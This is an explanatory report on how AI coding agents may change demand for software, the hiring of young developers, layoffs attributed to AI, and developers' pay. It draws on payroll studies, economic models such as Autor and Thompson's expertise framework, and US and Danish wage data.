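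Stephan Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, predicts more software and fewer developers. He thinks that companies lack good ideas rather than people to carry them out, and that AI is raising productivity faster than demand for developers is growing. Both claims imply that the elasticity is low, and he may be wrong about that. He also argues that much of the new software comes from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer and never will. That argument would hold even if the elasticity were high. *Jevons Inversion* similarly objects that miners still had to dig the coal when its use became more efficient, whereas AI may make software cheaper by removing the need for the specialist.

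Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt this. They point out that Fortran, COBOL (a language for business programs) and SQL (a language for querying databases) all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon write their own programs. They argue that this never happened because the hard part was making good decisions and being accountable for them, rather than learning the syntax.

They are more convincing about some kinds of software than others. A restaurant owner who has an agent write a program to make a weekly rota for six waiters can check each rota by looking at it, and a mistake does little harm. It would be reckless to build a payroll system for 6,000 employees that way, because it has to follow tax law, protect private data and work on the same day every month. The restaurant owner would never have hired a developer, so the rota program takes no work away from developers, but it does mean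 that some of the growth in software creates no jobs for them.

Both sides cite accounting as a precedent. Lerner says that spreadsheets let every company do its own bookkeeping, and that accountants are doing fine because they moved on to harder problems. Fortune (2026) says accounting software sharply reduced the number of bookkeeping jobs even as the wider industry grew. Both claims can be true, but the accountants' success is little comfort to anyone whose skill was bookkeeping. Fortune also notes that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run.

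Falling prices can even delay demand. Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on software testing, observes in *Programming deflation* that cheaper programs are a reason to write more of them today. But a customer who is in no hurry may wait if the same program will be cheaper next year.

### Would personal agents make most apps unnecessary?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman recalled Steinberger saying that personal agents might kill off 80 per cent of apps, and Steinberger agreed. An agent with access to its owner's location and sleep data can track meals and adjust gym workouts, so Steinberger sees no reason to pay for separate apps that do this. The agent can also control his speakers directly.

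If he is right, price cuts may do little to save those apps. Bessen's model assumes that a product has no close substitute whose price is also changing much. A personal agent would be such a substitute for many apps, so people might want fewer apps at any price.

But losing 80 per cent of apps would not mean losing 80 per cent of developers' work. Steinberger expects some apps to survive as APIs, which let one program use another directly. A food delivery company whose customers order through their agents still needs software to pass orders to restaurants and take payments. He also expects new services, such as ways for agents to spend an allowance, and a lot more software overall. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most software engineers work inside companies that don't sell software.

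So far, customers are still buying commercial software. Malo, Yu and Qiu report in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) that purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 per cent of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6 per cent in 2025, while the share that companies built for themselves fell slightly. These statistics value in-house software by what its developers earn, so a team that built twice as much for the same pay would not raise the in-house figure. But in a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which the paper cites, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the functionality with coding agents.

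AI agents can also build a rough replacement for a commercial program more easily than a finished one. Malo and colleagues describe an open-source project that used agents to imitate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs. The agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but according to the project's own plans, the typical program was only half ready for real work. Malo and colleagues call the near-total disappearance of paid applications by 2036 an "extreme hypothesis". Yet demand can disappear quickly when people find something more convenient. Programmers posted about 113,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 but only 986 in September 2026, although the site had been declining for years before ChatGPT.

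### When software needs no human labour

Programming jobs can't keep growing without limit as AI becomes more productive, although the formula, taken literally, implies that they would with an elasticity above 1. One reason is that elasticity tends to fall as the price does. The other is that AI may start to produce some software with no human work, and extra demand for that software would then create no jobs.

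Suppose people buy four times as much software as before, but only a tenth of it still needs a programmer. Programmers then help make only 40% as much software as before. If they are also twice as productive, employment falls to 20% of its old level. If the share that needs a programmer falls to zero, so does employment, whatever the elasticity of demand.

Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. But in 2018 he limited his analysis to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations. In 2026 he named two ways that software jobs could fall: software could be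 produced without human labour, or people could have enough of it. He thinks people will still be needed in the near future to design products and check that the software matches the design.

Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that he was right about the tools they studied. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that when AI becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to people, producers use only about 2.5 per cent more AI for each hour of human work. So even very cheap AI leaves a lot for people to do. The estimate describes past tools, though, and could rise as agents get better at deciding and checking. Some code changes at Google already need no human help.

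### Software, developers and hand coding

Even strong growth in developers' jobs would do little to preserve paid hand coding. If AI doubles developers' productivity, the elasticity is 1.5 and the other assumptions hold, customers buy 2.83 times as much software and employers need 1.41 times as many developers. But if each developer used to code by hand for 12 hours of a 40-hour week and now does so for only one, total paid hand coding falls by 88 per cent. The number of developers would have to grow twelvefold to keep it at its old level.

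The low elasticity of substitution does not sustain demand for hand coding either, because it describes the whole job of producing software. For the single step of writing a function, an agent's code is often a close substitute for a person's. A developer may still write some functions by hand, perhaps because the agent keeps getting them wrong, but employers have no reason to pay for more hand coding when customers want more software.

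## Employment and hiring in software since 2022

Software jobs in the United States have held up fairly well since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but far fewer young people now have them. *What is really happening to jobs*, a research review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing in 2026, though more slowly than before.

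ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, found that the country had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Bessen's figures instead show an increase, and the two may differ because ADP has data only on companies that use its services. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for a decline that early, since coding agents were hardly usable at the time.

### What the payroll records show

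ADP's records also provide the most detailed evidence on young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that used ADP's payroll service every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Using a fixed set prevents ADP's gains and losses of clients from being mistaken for changes in employment. But it leaves out new companies, so the data would miss any start-ups hiring young developers whom established firms turned away.

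The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or how much people use AI for them. Their main measure comes from a 2024 study in which GPT-4 rated how easily language models could take on each task in the O*NET database. Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, customer service representatives and chief executives.

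A high exposure score doesn't mean that an occupation will shrink. Chief executives have high scores, for example, but few people expect AI to replace them soon. The scores also don't account for how much more customers will buy when AI makes something cheaper, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had jobs in the more exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations. The ratio of the two is

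0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so employment was about 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. In July 2025 the same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 per cent.

Of the 21 missing workers, only 11 represent an actual fall in employment. The other 10 are counted because employers in less exposed occupations, such as home health aides, took on more young people. They belong in the count only if the exposed occupations would have grown equally fast without AI, which nobody can observe.

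Older workers had no comparable shortfall. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 are too few to change these totals much. They made up 7.4 per cent of workers in November 2022, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations, so an 11 per cent fall in their employment there removed only about half a per cent of all jobs.

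### Software developers by age

Developers follow the same pattern as occupations exposed to AI in general. The study's appendix charts their employment by age, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the chart every month. In October 2026, the chart showed large declines since November 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for all older groups.

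Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, reports that employment among the youngest developers fell by close to 20 per cent between its 2022 peak and September 2025. The chapter's list of highlights mistakenly dates the fall from 2024, and news reports have repeated the error, which makes the decline look much faster than it was. The AI Index took its figure from an earlier version of the ADP study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's result.

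### Fewer hires rather than more departures

A company can end up with fewer young developers without dismissing any. Suppose it employs 400 developers aged 22 to 25, 100 of each age. Every year 100 turn 26, and 100 new 22-year-olds join. If the company starts hiring only 80 a year, after four years it will have 320 developers in that age group, or 20 per cent fewer.

Payroll records suggest that the employment gap between young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI came from a difference in hiring, not from layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the rates at which people in each age group joined and left firms, and both rates have fallen at every age since 2022. Among young workers, the drop in departures was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest than where it was lowest. If companies were dismissing young workers and giving their work to AI, one would expect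 departures to have fallen less, or risen, in the most exposed occupations.

These departures include resignations as well as layoffs, so layoffs could have risen without increasing total departures if resignations fell by more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations. But most of the evidence points to slower hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger), which covered 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, also found that junior employment fell because hiring slowed.

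A general slowdown in hiring probably made the problem worse for young developers, but it can't easily explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. They checked these groups because a slowdown alone might produce the overall pattern. Exposed occupations are more likely to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on companies hiring at that moment, while a warehouse worker of 22 may have had the job since 18.

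### Handing work to AI or working with it

An exposure score doesn't show whether AI does people's work or helps them do it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate the two. For the index, Anthropic's model Claude sorts a large sample of users' conversations by task and by the kind of help the user wanted.

Using Claude counts as automating if the user hands over a complete task, such as writing a function, or keeps returning with error messages for Claude to fix. It counts as complementary if the user wants to learn something, improve a draft together with Claude, or have it check their own work, such as the logic of a function they wrote.

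Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the most automating use, but there was no such pattern for complementary use. In a comparison of occupations that accounted for both kinds of use and total use, employment growth for 22–25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower when automating use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely values are spread). The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use.

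This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would spare occupations where people use AI as an assistant. It is also a bad sign for young programmers, because coding agents are designed to take over whole tasks, and as programmers move from assistants to agents, more of their AI use becomes automation. However, the index covers only Claude users, and what they ask it to do may differ from what their employers plan to do with AI.

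Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, than tacit knowledge, which they learn only through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In the delivery fee example, the meaning of `>=` is codified, while a programmer's sense that an order of exactly $50 will cause trouble is closer to tacit.

To test the idea, the researchers had an AI model score more than 7,500 job titles for their reliance on codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, so it only weakly supports the idea. If the explanation is right, companies that hire fewer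 beginners are also giving fewer people the practice they need to develop tacit knowledge.

### What else could explain the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, they write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

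The pandemic complicates comparisons between occupations more and less exposed to AI, because office and computer work held up better than in-person jobs even before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, and the first 13 points of that drop reversed the earlier rise.

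Relative employment returned to its old level around November 2022, then kept falling for more than three years. This is a reason to doubt that the end of the boom explains the whole fall, but a boom can have long after-effects. Developers hired at 23 in 2021 are now 28, and a company that still employs them may not need many beginners.

The timing fits less well with AI as the cause. Hiring in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022, when language models were still poor at programming. SIEPR cites two papers that date the start of the fall to between March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and the release of ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the payroll study, accepts that causes other than AI probably drove the early declines. With the study's broadest set of adjustments, the fall in exposed occupations is not statistically significant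 until 2024.

From then on, AI is a more plausible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that young people's employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 2.8 per cent in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4 per cent a year after that. The decline sped up while AI models were improving and interest rates had stopped rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested several explanations, using data from firms with records going back to 2018. They compared the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the change in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between occupations. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

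| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test, but it may miss what higher rates did to software companies. Its measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

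*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler argue that beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, so companies with many remote workers prefer experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records and got the opposite result: the link with AI exposure remained, and the link with remote work mostly disappeared. The findings therefore seem to depend heavily on the choice of data.

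Adjusting for education makes much more difference than either of the other two adjustments. After all three, the gap shrinks from about 18 points to 8 and is no longer statistically significant. The range runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3, so in a comparison of occupations with similar shares of graduates, the data are consistent with both a large effect and none.

Whether researchers should adjust for degrees is debatable. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. If graduates had a bad few years for some other reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to the truth. Researchers can't settle this with the data because exposure and education overlap so much. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

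Comparisons of occupations with similar shares of graduates give mixed results. Where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, as would be expected if AI were the cause. Where more than 70 per cent have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. Most software developers are graduates, so a poor job market for young graduates may explain more of their employment difficulties than the 19 per cent figure suggests.

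The gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out all computer occupations, so it isn't limited to software jobs. This counts against explanations that apply only to the technology industry, such as excessive hiring during the pandemic or a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. Neither can explain why there are fewer young customer service representatives, though both may explain part of the fall among young developers. The growth in older developers' employment is some evidence against the tax explanation, because the change made developers of every age more expensive.

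### How far the results carry over

The ADP clients in the study are larger than the average American employer, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. For professional, information and financial services, which include software companies, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The study may therefore be a better guide to software than to the economy as a whole.

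Another weakness is in the study's comparisons within the same firm, which remove the effect of a company's overall growth or decline. In the first version, from August 2025, these showed a fall in employment of about 11 per cent for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes developers. With newer and better-processed data and the same rules for choosing firms, the fall is about 5 per cent and no longer statistically significant. For the second most exposed fifth, it is still about 12 per cent.

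Some researchers doubt that AI is behind the weak job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compared Americans aged 22 to 27 who had a four-year degree with those who did not. On a scale where the average occupation scores 0, the graduates' AI exposure was 1.00 and the non-graduates' was −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the cause, it should have risen more among graduates.

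This is good evidence that AI isn't the main reason young Americans in general are struggling to find work. It is less informative about programmers, who are a small share of young graduates. The unemployment rate can also understate the problem, because it counts a computer science graduate working in a café as employed. But the institute notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen only slightly.

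According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark as in the American payroll records, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is a more direct challenge to the claim that AI caused the pattern, since one would then expect it to be stronger at firms that adopted AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find such a difference in the United States, where junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms compared with others.

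Neither result is conclusive, because firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, and firms that haven't adopted it may stop hiring beginners because they expect to adopt it. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in young developers' employment since 2024, and for little of what happened before then.

### Job postings are recovering, mostly for senior developers

Job postings for software developers have been increasing since early 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed, as reported by CNBC. In October 2026, US postings for software developers were almost 15 per cent higher than in late February 2025, while postings for all occupations had fallen by 7 per cent.

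Developer postings were still about 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level and would have to rise another 38 per cent to return to it. When the recovery began in February 2025, they must have been about 37 per cent below that level (0.725 / 1.15 ≈ 0.63). Postings also measure employers' intentions rather than jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI can lead employers to post more openings that they are less serious about filling.

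Senior positions accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Postings below senior level also increased, making up the other 29 per cent. The article doesn't give the share of postings that were senior in May 2025, so it is unclear how much the recovery favoured senior positions. Postings with AI in the job title accounted for 37 per cent of the growth, and many of those were probably senior too.

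Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, said that businesses still rely on developers to supervise automated coding, refine products and help clients adopt new technology. Most of this work is the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be hard to automate. Employers would also rather give it to experienced people, so the job postings and the payroll records are consistent.

SIEPR cites another encouraging result: companies that bought AI for their business increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, and those that spent the most per employee accounted for the increase. But successful companies can more easily afford both new staff and software, so AI may not have caused the growth. Even if it did, a company can add staff overall while hiring fewer beginners.

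### Layoffs and "AI washing"

Several software companies have blamed AI for large layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three of the best-known cases from 2026 and concluded that the companies were "AI washing", which means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons.

Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller, flatter teams possible. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who worked on Cash App, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She resigned after refusing a 75 per cent raise to stay.

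In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cited AI as the main reason. An activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts at the company, which has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs, in a variety of roles, were in the division that makes augmented reality products. If AI had been the reason, one would expect the cuts to fall on programmers and other workers whose jobs are exposed to AI throughout the company.

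The third case, Intuit's 3,000 job cuts in May, hardly counts as AI washing by the company. Journalists linked the cuts to deals that Intuit had just made with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mainly involved coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor report finding the same mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They have strong evidence that the companies had other motives, but weaker evidence on whether AI had any influence, because a company under pressure to save money may cut more jobs if it believes AI can do the work of the people it loses.

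A Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives suggests that expectations about AI have a large effect on staffing. Twenty-one per cent said they had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and another 39 per cent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 per cent said they had made large reductions because of AI they had already put to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap shows that executives, like everyone else, fall for misleading stories about AI and jobs, and some surely do. But cutting jobs because of a sincere forecast about AI is different from using AI as an excuse. AI contributes to job losses based on such a forecast even if it can't yet do the work, though the company may have to rehire if the forecast is wrong. AI can also lead to job losses without doing the work when companies cut staff to pay for AI investments, which SIEPR says some appear to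 be doing.

Companies have blamed AI for layoffs less often in official filings than in announcements. In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, whose layoffs affected 46 of the about 25,000 people covered by all the notices, or roughly 0.2 per cent. Yet by June, according to a headline that SIEPR cites, AI had become the most common reason employers gave for job cuts.

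Companies' announcements probably overstate AI's role, while their state filings may understate it, because the incentives differ. Investors may welcome news that AI has made a company more efficient, and in a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because this was received better than citing financial trouble. Ticking a box on a state form brings no such benefit and might attract unwelcome questions.

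Layoffs are an unreliable measure of AI's effect on jobs. When a company dismisses experienced developers, it has to pay severance, morale suffers, and it loses people who know its software well enough to direct an agent and catch its mistakes. Not replacing people who leave, or hiring fewer graduates, avoids most of these problems. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's influence mainly in merged roles and in positions that companies decide not to fill. Employers could still turn to layoffs if agents become good enough to work without experienced supervision. New York's figures end before the more capable models of autumn 2026 appeared.

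## What sets programmers' pay when a machine can do the task

A company that needs less coding can hire fewer people, pay them less, or do both. American employers have so far responded mostly by hiring fewer beginners, while developers' pay has risen nearly as fast as everyone else's. Agents have made many coding tasks far cheaper, but a developer's salary also pays for other work, and it depends on how many other people could do that work.

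### The price ceiling on hand coding

Employers will pay no more for hand coding than it costs to have an agent write the code and a person check it, unless they value human authorship.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a task takes eight hours by hand. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes government data, gives American developers' median pay as $65.38 an hour, so the task costs $523. An agent does the same task for $20, and a developer on the same pay spends an hour checking it, for a total of about $85. Someone who wants to do the task by hand and match that price can charge

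($20 + $65.38) / 8 ≈ $10.70 an hour

The checking matters more than the agent's price. If the agent were free, the hand coder could still charge about $8.20 an hour, but the ceiling rises quickly when the agent's work takes longer to check:

| Hours of checking | Total cost with an agent | Most a hand coder can charge per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $85 | $10.70 |
| 4 | $282 | $35.20 |
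| 7.7 | $523 | $65.40 |

The table leaves out any review of the handwritten version. Most teams have a colleague do one, and if that takes half an hour, the ceiling in the original example falls to about $6.60.

Few developers will have to accept such a rate, since a good hand coder can usually check an agent's code instead, at normal pay. If a developer codes by hand for 12 hours of a 40-hour week, an agent could do that coding for $30 at the rates in the example, with 1.5 hours of checking. That frees 10.5 hours, which the employer can fill with other useful work or use to employ fewer developers.

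Neither choice lowers pay for the other 28 hours to $10.70, because in those hours the developer sells judgement, responsibility for the result and knowledge of the business. For instance, the owner of the online shop may have promised free delivery to a few old customers, and an agent given only the code can't take that into account.

Losing a task to a machine can raise pay. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over?* describes an estimate by the economists Freund and Mann of what would happen if AI completely automated the processing and analysis of records. Pay would rise on average in occupations that involve a lot of this work, because people could spend the time on their other tasks. But a brilliant programmer who explains things badly would probably earn less if the job came to involve less coding and more work with clients.

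Even if salaries stay the same, a developer who finishes twice as many tasks costs the employer half as much per task. Employers seem to want this extra output. Salivio reports that 67 per cent of respondents to the DevITJobs survey in Europe had noticed more pressure to be productive because of AI tools.

### Autor and Thompson's expertise model

Pay for the tasks that machines don't do depends partly on who else can do them. Autor and Thompson (2025) build an economic model around this point in *Expertise*. They assume that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse. They also assume that an occupation's tasks are bundled, so each worker in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't.

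Automation changes who qualifies for the job. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, people with less training can do the rest, and the added competition for jobs pushes pay down. If it takes over the simple tasks, programmers spend more of their time on difficult ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with American accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting software took over basic bookkeeping but left accounting clerks with problems such as working out why two sets of accounts don't match. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, leaving inventory clerks with mostly counting and stocking.

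| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly simple | Mostly expert |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |

They found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task needs by the words in its official description, assuming that rare words specific to one field indicate specialised knowledge. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 per cent, and employment tended to fall. However, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026), employment may stay flat when machines take the simple tasks, and pay may stay flat when they take the expert ones.

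The model also assumes that the elasticity of demand for the occupation's output is above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks' jobs, which is that clerks became so productive that customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The reason matters to developers because a shortage of qualified people protects their pay, but a shortage of work does not.

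### Is coding the easy part or the hard part?

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, suggest that basic coding might be an inexpert task for a senior software engineer but specialised expertise for a junior developer. If so, an AI agent that does basic coding should raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior's. Coding is also the most expert task of many computer programmers, who work from other people's designs, so their pay should fall, as inventory clerks' pay did.

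The model's other prediction for these groups, that employment will rise, looks doubtful. Inventory clerks' jobs could multiply because warehouses still needed people to count and move things. But agents that write code can also write the tests and documentation that might otherwise have been left to junior developers. Employment of young developers has fallen. AI has made software easier to produce, but many of the newcomers, like the restaurant owner with a rota program, never apply for a developer's job.

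Beginners and experienced developers also compete within one occupation. If AI takes over the tasks that beginners do best, employers may expect more of everyone they hire. Developers as a whole would then resemble the accounting clerks, because those who qualify would earn more while others would find it harder to get started.

Coding doesn't yet fit Autor and Thompson's assumption that once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise behind it. Checking an agent's code still requires much of the knowledge needed to write it, so employers may keep paying for this knowledge after hand coding has lost most of its wage value. If agents become so reliable that nobody checks their code, the knowledge will lose value too. If agents also become better than people at design, they will have taken over senior engineers' expert tasks, and Autor and Thompson's model predicts that senior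 engineers' pay will fall as well.

Automation's effect on an occupation can reverse over time. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's software first removed the skilled parts of warehouse work. Robots may now take over the simple parts, which could make the remaining jobs scarcer, more technical and better paid. Programmers could see the opposite order, losing the simple parts of their work first and the skilled parts later.

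### Pay in the United States

Official figures show no collapse in pay up to May 2025. The 2024 medians come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Comparisons with 2022 have to use means, which very high salaries pull upwards. The 2022 means come from the Bureau's *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), and the developers' mean for 2025 comes from officeblues, a website that republishes the Bureau's data.

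| | Earlier pay | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, median | $133,080 (May 2024) | $135,980 | +2.2% |
| Computer programmers, median | $98,670 (May 2024) | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| Software developers, mean | $132,930 (May 2022) | $148,100 | +11.4% |
| All occupations, mean | $61,900 (May 2022) | $69,770 | +12.7% |

None of these changes takes account of inflation. Developers' pay grew slightly less than the average worker's over the three years.

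These statistics would be slow to show a turning point. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), each estimate combines six surveys from a three-year period, so the May 2025 figures include answers from as early as November 2022, which the Bureau adjusts to the later date. The figures also leave out bonuses that aren't tied to production, and they predate most of the improvement in coding agents.

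The Dallas Fed economist Scott Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose by 16.7 per cent after autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally, while employment in the sector fell by 5 per cent. Accounting clerks also saw pay rise as jobs fell. But computer systems design employs only 29 per cent of software developers, and its average pay includes workers in other occupations.

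Average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. Suppose a company has 80 senior developers on $150,000 and 20 juniors on $80,000, so the average is $136,000. If the number of juniors falls to 10, the average rises 4.6 per cent to about $142,200. Companies have been hiring fewer young developers, so this effect probably explains some of the growth in average pay.

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employers had adjusted through employment rather than base pay, also found that pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the gap has narrowed recently. One would expect the opposite if AI were making junior developers' expertise less valuable. The faster growth may be the same averaging effect, since the younger group's average pay would rise if companies cut back most on its lower-paid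 beginners.

To get around that problem, the researchers looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires, though for all exposed occupations rather than for developers alone. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew a little more slowly in the more exposed occupations, for both younger and older workers. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with AI exposure, while for older hires it rose modestly faster in exposed occupations.

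Davis found a clearer link with experience when he compared 205 occupations by their experience premium, which is how much more they pay experienced workers than beginners. In occupations with no premium, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. In occupations with some of the largest premiums, the same difference in exposure was associated with growth about 0.2 points higher. This fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners know and complements what experienced people know, but the effects are tiny compared with the change in hiring.

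### Danish workers who use AI

The evidence on whether people who use AI earn more is better in Denmark, because researchers there can link survey answers to official pay records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked the two for about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software development. They compared the monthly earnings of people who used AI chatbots with those of similar people who didn't, before and after November 2022.

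Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent if it didn't, but the gaps were as large before ChatGPT existed. By December 2024, chatbots had changed users' earnings by no more than 2 per cent on average, and the best estimate was close to zero. The result was the same for people who used them every day or said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

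Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for software developers either, although an estimate for a single occupation is less precise. Danish developers negotiate their pay individually, so rigid pay scales can't easily explain the result. Employers may be keeping the gains, since 85 per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Some workers may accept the same pay because chatbots make the job more pleasant, and others may overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

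Comparing AI users with non-users would miss a fall in pay that affected both, as would happen if agents lowered what employers would pay any developer. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at about 20 per cent. But the records end in 2024 and mostly concern chatbots that answered questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that can finish a day's coding.

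The chatbot users who did gain had changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but they were too few to affect the average. Aarhus University's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages* links AI to lower wages for people who stayed in the same position while their work changed a lot. Workers may need to change jobs before anyone pays them for new skills, although those who switch may have had the best prospects anyway.

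### Freelance coding

The price ceiling should affect freelancers sooner than employees. A client often buys one finished piece of work from a freelancer and can try an agent for the next one without firing anyone or renegotiating a salary.

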